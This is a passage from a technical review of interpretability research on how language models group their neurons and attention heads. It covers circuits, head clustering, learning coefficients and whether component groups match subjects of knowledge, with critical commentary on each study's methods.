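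This checks the score, though, not the communities. It uses only arithmetic prompts and keeps 40 neurons from one layer instead of five. The large search found an eight-neuron addition community in layers 18 and 19, but the study does not report how many of the eight are among the 28 or whether other communities contain the rest.

### Circuits for chosen tasks

Another comparison comes from circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for a particular task. Before the work on *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They began with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose "have" over "has". Fixing all but about 200 neurons at their average activity left the model's preference for the right verb nearly normal, while fixing only those 200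 nearly eliminated it.

Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same quality. Circuits made of the values that MLP layers add to the residual stream were about 100 times as large. Liu and colleagues built their functional networks in GPT-2 from values of this kind, which may be a poor unit for finding compact groups.

In the Instruct version of the model, Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, selected 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of the capital.

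Arora and colleagues removed the clusters in *ADAG* one at a time. Most removals made little difference, but removing one cluster led the model to answer "Texas" to the question about Dallas, with a probability of 93.4%.

The results on capitals show that small groups of neurons can take part in recalling a fact, but few of the communities found from ordinary text do. The prompts may explain the difference, since 50 questions about capitals trigger the same recall 50 times, while ten million ordinary passages rarely repeat any one fact but often contain the word "an". However, tests of the communities on millions of prompts can show whether a group matters beyond a single task, which circuits for chosen tasks can't.

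Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these neurons appeared for every task. Three of the four always-on neurons in the "an" experiment are among those 12. A few neurons therefore seem to matter for almost any prediction, and removing them along with a group would make the group look more important than it is.

Research on transcoders also supports treating neurons as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that roughly half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. These features also made up most of those that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder with another seed. But neurons were easy to interpret only at their highest activity and mixed several meanings at lower levels. They were also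 poor at detecting particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase fired on it in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. It is therefore a little surprising that common phrases form the largest class of communities, but several neurons that each respond to many things may together single out one phrase.

### What the search would miss

The method scores and removes neurons only at the last position. In a prompt such as "2+5=", other neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and the method cannot connect those neurons to the ones that produce the answer. This limitation probably matters most in the early layers. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues found that the layer-0 neuron with the largest effect on the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

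The graph contains no attention heads, and the heads stay active in every test. The community that copies names probably receives the names from heads such as the induction heads in GPT-2 small, but Shilov and colleagues did not test this. Some of their communities may be the MLP parts of larger groups that include heads.

At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one community. A neuron that helps with both plurals and verb agreement has to go with one or the other, which may separate neurons that work together. Combining six resolutions allows some overlap but does not solve the problem, because the same restriction applies at every resolution.

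Finally, the search is more likely to find computations that occur often and depend on a few strong neurons. If 1,000 neurons in a layer each have a small effect, few of them will reach the top five, and a community of at most 128 neurons cannot replace them. Failing to find a community for an ability is therefore not evidence that the ability has no components of its own.

For addition, the apparent size of a group depends heavily on the method used to find it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits in Llama 3 8B for the different digits of a sum. On average, one of these circuits includes 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer, whereas the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B make up 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Both results can be right if a few neurons make most of the contribution and thousands of others make small adjustments. The size of the addition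 group then depends mainly on how large a neuron's contribution must be for it to count as a member.

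## Groupings of attention heads

Shilov and colleagues searched only neurons. Attention heads are easier to compare exhaustively because a model has far fewer of them. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144. Researchers have grouped heads by their attention patterns, by the connections between their weights, by how they develop during training and respond to changes in the data, and by the tasks they support.

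### Attention patterns and redundancy

In 2019, Clark and colleagues grouped the attention heads in BERT, an early Google language model, by the similarity of their attention patterns. Some heads followed a grammatical relation, and others connected a pronoun to the noun it refers to. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this study among the evidence that many heads are redundant. Redundancy alone could produce clusters, since heads that do nearly the same thing will look alike on most measures.

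The 2026 study looks for redundancy in the vectors that attention heads compute. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, then uses the results to take a weighted average of value vectors. The study used about 30,000 tokens of web text to test how well a linear map could predict one head's vectors from another's. For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, the median R² for a pair of heads was 0.57 in one analysis and about 0.50 in another. When the five best predictors of each head were combined, the average R² rose to 0.76. In a copy of the model with random weights, the average for a pair was below 0.05, so the relation comes from training.

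The redundancy can be used to save memory. A model normally keeps the keys and values of all heads in memory while it generates text. The researchers halved this memory by storing only some heads' vectors and reconstructing the rest. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 percentage points for Falcon3-10B, 5.5 for Qwen3-32B and 9.9 for Llama-3.1 8B, so the heads are far from interchangeable.

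Across training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a head's best predictor was usually in another layer at first, but more often in the same layer after 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Over the same period, the heads in a layer computed their keys from increasingly similar parts of the residual stream. The measure of similarity is the total of each head's dimensions minus the number they use between them. For example, two heads that each use 128 dimensions, and 200 between them, share 56.

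However, one head can predict another without resembling it. If nearly all the variation in the stream lay in 100 directions, a head with 128-dimensional keys could preserve that variation, and its keys would then predict those of any other head, whatever their roles. The paper proves that random heads predict one another badly, but the proof assumes inputs that vary equally in every direction. In trained models, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Wang notes that a single dimension holds 43% of the variance in GPT-Neo-125M. Applying random heads to a trained model's activations would be a better control. If most pairs of heads predict each other moderately well, the heads form something closer to one large group than to separate clusters.

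Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads by attention and then tested the groups by ablation. For each of 2,000 passages, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on any position and whether it was above or below that head's median. Two heads are similar if they tend to focus sharply on the same passages, even if on different words. Xu estimated the direct links between heads with the statistical model that Bhalla and colleagues used for SAE features, and applied spectral clustering.

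The method makes some use of prior labels. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched known types of head, and picked a cluster to test partly because its heads were of one type. The match between clusters and types is therefore partly a result of selection, so the ablations are the more informative test.

In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the chosen clusters passed on both artificial repeated sequences and natural text. One cluster in OLMo consists of five of the 16 heads in the first layer, all of which attend strongly to the current token. Removing them raised the loss on repeated sequences by 1.85, slightly more than removing all 16 heads did. Removing five random sets of heads from the same layer, one set at a time, raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69. But even with all its heads intact, the model's top prediction on these sequences was right only 1% of the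 time. The result therefore shows that the five heads affect the output, but gives little evidence about how the model copies when it succeeds.

The method failed in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu found no usable clusters until sorting the passages by which experts the model had used. The clusters then matched the known head types about three standard deviations better than random sorting would explain. Yet removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Evidently, heads can form a statistically clear cluster because something upstream drives them all, even if they don't do a useful job together.

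### Connections between weights

Wang defines the similarity of two heads by their potential to communicate, using only the weights. An earlier head's output can change a later head's keys, queries or values, and Wang treats these as three separate channels. For each channel, the score C described earlier measures how much the directions the earlier head writes overlap with those the later head reads through it.

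To select the strong channels, Wang converts each score to

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is taken over the scores of all pairs with the same type of channel and the same number of layers between them, and MAD is the median distance from it. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. An ordinary standard deviation would work badly here because the strong channels inflate it by up to five times. Wang then sets a threshold, about 3 in GPT-2 small, so that at most 5% of the selected channels of each type should be there by chance.

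The 1,051 selected channels link 717 pairs of heads, and a link has more weight if it includes more than one channel. The links join 133 of the model's 144 heads into one connected graph. The Louvain algorithm divides this graph into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity Q of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the 12 layers. Wang ran the algorithm with ten random seeds, and nine runs gave five communities while one gave six. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the first division and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67.

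Wang tests single channels against chance but does not compare Q with its value for rewired graphs, so the Q of 0.283 may be no higher than chance. An approximate formula for random graphs, based on work by Guimerà and colleagues, gives about 0.27 for 133 nodes with an average of 10.8 links each. The formula ignores link weights, the unequal number of links per head and the lack of links between heads in the same layer, so only rewiring the actual graph would settle the question. The agreement between runs is better evidence of real structure, since a random graph usually has many different divisions with almost the same Q.

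The positions of the induction heads provide further evidence. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has already recorded at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head uses this information to find "Potter" and copy it. The mechanism also works on random tokens, so researchers can identify induction heads by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring which heads attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

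All five induction heads that Wang identified in this way fall into the same community in every run. Random assignment to communities of these sizes would put all five together about once in 440 cases. One obvious link between them is that their keys all get their strongest input from the same previous-token head, in layer 4. The map thus recovers a known circuit without any information about behaviour.

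The ablations suggest that this 30-head community contains backups for the previous-token head. Fixing that head at its average output removed 1.9% of the model's gain from repetition, and doing the same to the 24 other members that are not induction heads removed 13.5%. Fixing all 25 together removed 72.9%. Ablating heads one at a time would miss most of this effect.

Wang repeated the experiment on five other models, using the community with the most induction heads in each. The table gives the share of the gain from repetition that each ablation removed.

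| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The result for GPT-2 medium is impressive because the community matters even though the five most obvious induction heads hardly do. The results for the larger models are less convincing. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, which is too many for a unit specialized for copying. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads does so much damage that the test is uninformative, as Wang acknowledges.

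Wang tested only the community with the induction heads, so the functions of the other four communities in GPT-2 small are unknown. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but a model may rarely use some of them.

Heads in different communities may also share connections. Wang pooled the scores of all heads to find directions in the stream that many of them use, and selected the two most related to position. Deleting these two directions removed 82% to 96% of the gain from repetition in six models, the largest of which was Pythia-6.9B. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7, a severe increase. Copying may therefore be concentrated in a few directions but inseparable from the other functions that use them.

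### Development during training

Heads start training with random weights and gradually take on different roles. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) groups heads by how this process unfolds in a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP neurons.

Their measure describes how precisely training has fixed a head's weights. Consider all the small changes to the weights that raise the loss by less than t. The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of this set shrinks as t does:

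volume ∝ t^λ (approximately, for small t)

For a single weight w whose change raises the loss by w², the permitted range runs from −√t to √t, so λ is ½. If the loss rises only by w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly as t decreases, and λ is ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0. A head therefore has a high coefficient if the data constrain many of its weights tightly. In the "refined" version, only the weights of one head vary. Researchers can also measure the loss on a restricted set of text, such as source code.

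Nobody can compute such a volume directly for thousands of weights. The researchers take many small random steps from the trained weights, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point, and average the rise in loss. They are more confident in the ranking of the estimates than in their exact values.

They estimated the coefficient of every head throughout training and clustered the curves with k-means. The clusters matched four types of head that they had identified separately: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which help predict common short sequences of tokens. Heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, ended training with low coefficients. Second-layer heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients.

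The match is remarkable because the curves contain no information about where the heads attend. But it covers only 16 heads, and the multigram type includes every head that did not fit the other definitions. Heads of one type can also differ in ways that the ordinary curves don't show. The two induction heads had almost the same final coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablating that head most harmed predictions of repeated text with punctuation and special characters.

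### Sensitivity to changes in the data

A related measure, susceptibility, describes how a head responds when one kind of text becomes slightly more common in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced it and tested it on the same two-layer design, which has about 3 million parameters. They don't need to retrain the model. For a token in its context, the susceptibility of a head is, slightly simplified,

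χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where L is the loss on all text, ℓ is the loss on that token, and the covariance is over small random changes to the weights. Suppose the changes to a head that harm the model overall do even more harm to its prediction of "Potter" after the second "Harry". The susceptibility is then negative, and the researchers infer that the head helps to predict the token. If such changes make "Potter" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head was probably holding the token back.

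Baker and colleagues collected these values for many tokens and applied principal component analysis across the heads of each layer. The first component was nearly the same for every head and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component had one sign for all the heads in the induction circuit (the two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one current-token head) and the opposite sign for the rest. The same separation appeared in four models trained with different seeds.

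The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so the induction circuit is far from the dominant structure by this measure. Any component with mixed signs divides the heads into two groups, whether or not natural groups exist. The result is interesting because the groups match the known circuit in both layers. If the signs were random but not all equal, eight heads would split in one particular way about once in 127 cases.

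Susceptibilities can group tokens as well as heads. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, plotted tokens by their susceptibilities in the same model at several stages of training. Repeated sequences separated from other text as the induction circuit formed, and spaces and line breaks formed their own group. The overall arrangement was similar in four training runs. The plots use UMAP, but the average susceptibilities of each kind of token also support the main observations.

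In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in context. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign share one. About half the clusters matched a feature in SAEs for Pythia-70M. The clusters group tokens by how the heads respond to them, so they do not group the heads themselves.

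### Results for larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested whether their token clusters from Pythia-14M remain clustered in larger models. They measured conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. Random groups have a conductance of about 1, and the Pythia-14M clusters stayed well below that in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that larger models are harder to sample and respond to more patterns at once.

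Researchers have applied the learning coefficient and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. But Ji, Wang and Sun write in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) that nobody had compared the results at this scale with a mechanism identified by other means. They also question the usual sampling method because, with standard settings, it moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer measures the region around the trained weights. Settings strict enough to prevent this provide almost no information about the loss.

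They therefore developed a restricted version and applied it to all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 heads and 16 MLP layers) at 154 stages of training. They used the task of choosing the right closing bracket in nested sequences, because they had already found a circuit for it by intervention. Changes in how sharply the loss rises around a component's weights had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating that component. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the continued growth of components that had already joined the circuit.

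Geometry and function are thus related at a billion parameters, but too loosely for geometry to replace ablations. The study also found that the more strongly changes to the weights of two components interacted, the more the effect of ablating both tended to differ from the sum of the separate effects. But the comparison covers only one bracket-matching circuit, so it is still unclear whether the distinct types found among 16 heads have counterparts in larger models.

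### Heads for reasoning tasks

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, grouped attention heads by the kind of reasoning step they take part in. They began with eight functions from cognitive science: retrieval from the text, recall of knowledge, understanding of meaning, understanding of grammar, calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They used GPT-4o to break questions from five standard data sets into subquestions and assign one function to each. Human annotators then removed badly structured examples and corrected the labels, which left 570 questions with 3,402 subquestions.

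For every part, the researchers recorded each head's output on five important tokens of the answer and trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs. A head scored highly for a function if its output contributed strongly to that prediction. This method selects heads whose activity helps predict the type of question, which may not be the heads the model uses to answer it. For example, the activity of many heads could indicate that a question involves calculation just because they respond to numbers.

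The researchers tested the selection by scaling the chosen heads' outputs to almost zero and comparing the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. The table gives results for Llama3.1-8B-instruct. Its percentages show how often the answer stayed close to the model's original answer, not how often it was correct.

| Function | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|
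| Retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Knowledge recall | 83.8% | 38.4% |
| Understanding of meaning | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Calculation | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Inference | 70.2% | 52.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Decision-making | 90.9% | 4.5% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, and the same is true for most functions in the other five models. In Llama3.2-3B, for example, it is not true for calculation, where masking the selected heads changed fewer answers than masking random heads did. Some of the tests are also small. The percentages for decision-making are consistent with a sample of 22 questions, and those for grammar, which the table omits, with a sample of about five.

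Masking the calculation heads reduced accuracy on 100 mathematical word problems from 82% to 38% in Llama3.1-8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3-8B. In one example, a model still explained sensibly how to solve two equations but gave 27 × 4 as 100. The masking seems to have damaged calculation in particular, although the researchers report no comparison with masking random heads for these problems.

The groups are not always small or specific to one function. In Llama3.1-8B, 59 of the 1,024 heads are for calculation and 139 are for inference. Masking the retrieval heads in that model changed more recall answers than masking the recall heads did (33.3% stayed the same, compared with 38.4%). Masking the recall heads had much less effect on retrieval. In Qwen3-8B, masking the retrieval heads harmed recall no more than masking random heads did. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that each function depends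 most on its own heads holds for only one of the two models on this measure.

They also plotted the heads by their importance for the eight functions, and the heads for logical reasoning, inference and decision-making lay close together. These functions overlap by definition, so part of this closeness may come from similar questions. Since the researchers supplied the eight categories, the method cannot show whether the model's processing is divided in some other way.

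### Whether the groupings agree

The groupings agree best on induction heads. Weight connections put the induction heads of GPT-2 small in one community, and learning coefficients and susceptibilities distinguish induction heads from other heads in a two-layer model. This is encouraging, but induction is the best understood behaviour of heads and the one researchers most often use to check new methods. Agreement on it is weak evidence that the groupings are right about the hundreds of heads whose roles are unknown.

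The methods draw different boundaries between heads. Clustering by the learning coefficient separates previous-token heads from induction heads, because they develop differently. Wang's map puts the main previous-token head in the same community as the induction heads it feeds, and susceptibilities also group the two kinds together. The first method groups heads by role and the other two group them by circuit, so both divisions can be correct.

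Heads from the same circuit do not always fall in the same community either. In all ten of Wang's runs, one of GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads fell outside the community that contained the other two.

Attention patterns are a poor guide to function at some stages of training. Xu examined heads that learn to attend to the first token of a text. About 2 billion training tokens before this attention pattern had formed, ablating these heads already harmed predictions in two models. At one stage, previous-token heads showed a sharp pattern, but ablating them had no detectable effect.

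No published study has applied all four kinds of grouping to the same heads and measured how well they agree. Pythia-160M would be a good place to start, because its training checkpoints are public, Wang has already mapped its 144 heads, and it is small enough for repeated sampling and ablation. Two groupings could have a low ARI and both be valid, since one may capture roles and the other circuits. A more useful test would be to ablate the clusters from each grouping on the same set of tasks and see which clusters most reduce performance on a single task while leaving the others largely unaffected.

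## Whether the groups match subjects of knowledge

Ma and colleagues chose eight reasoning functions in advance and looked for heads that matched them. To find out whether a model has groups for subjects such as biology or law, researchers instead have to form the groups without using subject labels, then compare them with labels from an independent source, using a score such as the ARI or the AMI. They also need to rule out other explanations for a match, because texts on different subjects usually differ in genre, format and vocabulary too, and sometimes in language. A model could group them by any of these.

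Suppose a researcher runs a model on biology exam questions and history articles and finds two groups that match the subjects perfectly. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1, but it would also be 1 if the labels were "exam question" and "article". Adding equal numbers of biology articles and history exam questions would show whether the model groups by subject or by format. The ARI would stay at 1 for the property it groups by and be about 0 for the other. Published comparisons rarely vary subject and format independently in this way.

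### Answer letters, repeated examples and subject names

Researchers in this area often use exam questions because they come with subject labels. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used about 9,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They grouped the prompts, not the model's components, by each layer's vector at the last token. Their algorithm finds dense regions without a preset number of groups.

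When the prompt contained only the question, the ARI between groups and subjects stayed below 0.27. When five solved examples from the same subject preceded the question, the ARI reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. In the best layer of Llama-3-8B, 75 of the 77 groups consisted mostly of a single subject.

However, the examples came from a set that has only five per subject, so all the anatomy prompts contain the same five solved questions in varying order, followed by a different final question. The groups may reflect this shared text as much as the subject. Using different examples for each prompt would test this. Even without examples, groups from related fields, such as medicine and biology, tended to lie near one another.

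In later layers, the groups were more closely related to the answer. After Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on similar questions, most prompts formed a few large groups, within which over 90% of prompts had the same answer letter. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) also found in a pilot experiment that prompts with answer choices clustered by the letter the model was about to pick, so they left the choices out of their tests on subjects.

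A prompt may contain the name of its subject. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes a dimension that reliably indicates high school chemistry questions and consistently fires on words such as "school chemistry" in the prompt. This dimension could match the subject labels almost perfectly while detecting little more than a heading. Another dimension responds to words such as "sulfuric" and "iodine", which is closer to a subject, but it may still detect only chemical vocabulary.

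### Weight matrices and cognitive skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for groups among much larger units, the weight matrices of a model. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, each with about seven billion parameters. Every layer has four such matrices for attention and three for the MLP, which makes 224 in a model with 32 layers. Their method has five steps:

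1. Collect 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU. For up to 100 questions from each set, have GPT-3.5 choose the skills needed from a list of 53, such as working memory, planning and empathy. Let Sᵢⱼ be the number of questions in set j that need skill i.
2. For each set, estimate how much each weight contributes to the model's performance, and remove the least important weights.
3. Score matrix k for set j as Rⱼₖ = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × (share of the matrix's weights that remain).
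4. Combine the two tables into a score for each skill and matrix, Bᵢₖ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ Rⱼₖ. The link between matrices k and l is then Σᵢ Bᵢₖ Bᵢₗ.
5. Thin out the dense network with a partly random procedure, run the Louvain algorithm 100 times, and combine the results.

The same scores also give a network of skills, in which two skills are strongly linked if they depend on the same matrices. The researchers compared the communities in this network with four categories from cognitive science: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The ARI ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, and an adjusted mutual information score from about −0.05 to 0.10. Neither improved in any of the three models or with any amount of pruning. By this measure, skills from the same cognitive category don't seem to depend on the same matrices.

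The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, and the differences were statistically significant in every model. But the method makes such differences almost inevitable, because it links two matrices more strongly when they score highly for the same skills and then builds the communities from these links. Shuffling the skill labels among the 174 question sets and repeating the whole procedure would show how large the differences would be by chance.

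The communities also depend on fairly subtle variation between question sets. If every question set left the same share of each matrix in place, the link between two matrices would be proportional to the product of their total link weights. Modularity subtracts exactly this amount, so there would be no communities to find. The subtraction leaves the variation between question sets and noise from the random thinning. Bhandari and colleagues note that the thinned network differs from run to run.

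The skill labels are also a weakness. They include auditory processing speed and echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound), which no written question can require. GPT-3.5 labelled the questions by the skills a person would need to answer them, but a model may answer them in some other way. If the labels are largely noise, the ARI will be near 0 even if the model is well organised.

Another problem is that the accuracy term can give more weight to tests the model cannot do than to tests it can. If a model answers 25% of the four-choice questions in a set correctly both before and after pruning, which is no better than guessing, that set gets full weight. A set on which accuracy falls from 80% to 50% gets a weight of only 0.7, although the model clearly had the tested ability before pruning.

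### Training only the matching matrices

The researchers then tested whether the communities are useful for fine-tuning. They matched question sets with communities that had similar skill profiles, and trained the model on those questions by changing only the matrices in the community, an equal number of random matrices, or all the matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community changed its weights more than the other methods did, but gave no clear advantage over training random matrices.

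This is weak evidence against specialised communities, because each random matrix was of the same type as the community matrix it replaced and came from only one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may well have similar functions, in which case both choices would succeed. The validation sets also had only 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure could have a standard error of up to five percentage points, enough to hide a modest advantage.

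Training everything could also have worked better simply because it adjusts far more weights, however skills are arranged. Fine-tuning tests where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it already stores a skill. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are widely distributed, and compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals. Their results fit that conclusion but don't rule out compact groups, particularly within a matrix. A matrix contains millions of weights, so groups such as the six neurons for "an" would be invisible at this scale.

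The study provides even less evidence about subjects, because it compares the communities only with skills. But it produced a pruning pattern for each of the 174 question sets, and MMLU's questions already have subject labels. A more direct test, which wouldn't need GPT-3.5, would be to check whether biology and medicine questions produce similar patterns and whether physics questions produce a different one.

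### Tasks that use attention heads in similar ways

Hu and Ramachandran (2026) compared a broader range of tasks in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, a study of what goes wrong when developers store weights with fewer bits to save memory. As a preliminary step, they ran nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 22 tasks. For each task, they recorded how far each attention head's activity differed from its average over all tasks. They then grouped the tasks by the cosine similarity between these profiles.

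The clearest division was into two groups, with formal tasks on one side and everything else on the other. All nine models drew this line in the same place. A finer division into five groups was also largely stable:

| Group | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Formal and structured | Matching brackets, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, simple algorithms |
| Short-context completion | The last word of a passage, the noun that a pronoun refers to, science questions from OpenBookQA |
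| Reading comprehension | Questions about a given passage |
| Factual retrieval | Quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*, facts from Wikidata |
| Multiple-choice selection | Science questions from ARC, everyday physical problems, the most likely continuation of a scene |

OpenBookQA and ARC both contain elementary science questions, but OpenBookQA falls in the same group as pronoun puzzles, while ARC falls in the same group as everyday physical problems. A grouping by subject would have put them together. Hu and Ramachandran conclude that the groups depend more on what a task demands than on its surface label.

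But format could explain much of this. All the reading comprehension tasks include a passage, and many of the formal tasks are full of symbols, so a model that responded only to how a prompt looks might produce similar groups. Presenting the same science questions in several formats would help separate the effect of format from the effect of what a task demands. The researchers also named the groups after seeing them, so there are no independent labels and no agreement score.

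Tasks are grouped together if they have similar profiles, meaning that they raise and lower the activity of the heads in a similar pattern, so different groups can involve the same heads. The profiles were also a poor guide to what matters for performance. Across 198 combinations of task and model, the shift in a task's profile after compression had a correlation of 0.38 with the loss of accuracy, which fell to 0.05 after controlling for the model and the type of task.

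### Places grouped by the moves they allow

In a language model, it is hard to separate what a feature is about from what the model uses it for. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a much simpler case in which both are known. Their model, TaxiGPT, has the same shape as GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, but was trained only on random walks through the streets of Manhattan instead of ordinary text. Each walk consists of an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the model learns to predict the next turn.

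The researchers computed a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by averaging the model's internal state over visits to the intersection and subtracting the average over all intersections. They therefore knew what every direction stood for without training an SAE. At layer 18, they divided the directions into 104 clusters with k-means and compared these with two sets of labels. The first labeled each intersection by its set of legal moves, of which there are 104 distinct sets. The second labeled each intersection by which of 104 areas of the map it was in.

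The AMI was 0.574 with legal moves and only 0.192 with location. Intersections at opposite ends of Manhattan can therefore have similar directions if they have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, from a psychological term for the actions a situation allows.

The comparison is somewhat biased against location. Legal moves form natural categories, but k-means set the borders between areas, so two adjacent intersections can count as being in different areas. Location also affects the directions in ways that clustering can miss. A linear map predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988 for both. Among intersections with the same legal moves, those closest geographically had a mean cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for those farthest apart.

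Two simpler measures also support the role of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for its own set of legal moves than to any other average. This figure is slightly inflated because each average includes the direction being tested. For 61% of intersections, the most similar direction belonged to an intersection with the same legal moves.

This arrangement makes errors less harmful. The directions overlap, so the model sometimes confuses one intersection with another. When it soon recovered, the two intersections typically had the same legal moves, so the next turn was still legal. But the grouping depends on the training data. In a network of the same shape trained on nearly shortest routes, only 41% of directions were closest to their own group's average.

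The result fits the training task, which rewards the model for predicting the next turn, not for mapping the city. Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, so they too might group features by the words that can follow. The same legal moves recur all over Manhattan, so an intersection's location is nearly independent of the moves it allows. But the subject of a text strongly affects which words are likely, so grouping features by the words that can follow could produce groups that look like subjects.

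### The evidence for subject groups

The evidence for subject groups is strongest for very broad and very narrow categories. The broad ones are the SAE lobe for code and mathematics and the group of formal tasks that Hu and Ramachandran found. These partly match a subject of knowledge, since people study programming, but it isn't clear whether discussing programming in plain English would activate the same components as code does.

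The narrow groups of features for China and other countries each clearly carry information about a particular country, but a set of ten such groups is not a group for geography. The neuron communities for the vocabulary of a field, which are intermediate in breadth, mattered for few ordinary predictions in Llama-3.1-8B. This gives little support to the idea that large subject groups contribute much to the model's predictions.

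According to *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024), the neurons most relevant to questions from different academic subjects form distinct regions in Llama-2-7B, some of them in layers 10 to 15. Neurons for different languages were more scattered.

The evidence for these regions is a set of heat maps showing where the neurons lie in the model. A concentration in certain layers is meaningful, but the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neurons lying side by side in a layer are not evidence of a functional region. A better test would compare the number of neurons that different subjects share with the number shared by different sets of questions on the same subject.

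*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the neurons that best predict when a model will make something up differ between domains such as science, law and code. The paper suggests that each domain may have its own store of knowledge, whose neurons behave differently when retrieval fails, or that the domains may require different kinds of reasoning, such as analogy in science and precedent in law. The second explanation groups neurons by use, and the paper suggests that it would explain why the neurons for finding security flaws in code were the most distinctive.

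### Biology against physics

To test finer subjects, researchers need texts that differ only in subject. Armstrong and colleagues come closest. They compared English exam questions, without the answer choices, from four domains: quantitative subjects (including physics), biomedical subjects, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They used three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 MLP neurons.

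For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activity over all tokens in a domain and computed

share = (activity in the domain) / (sum of its activity in all four domains)

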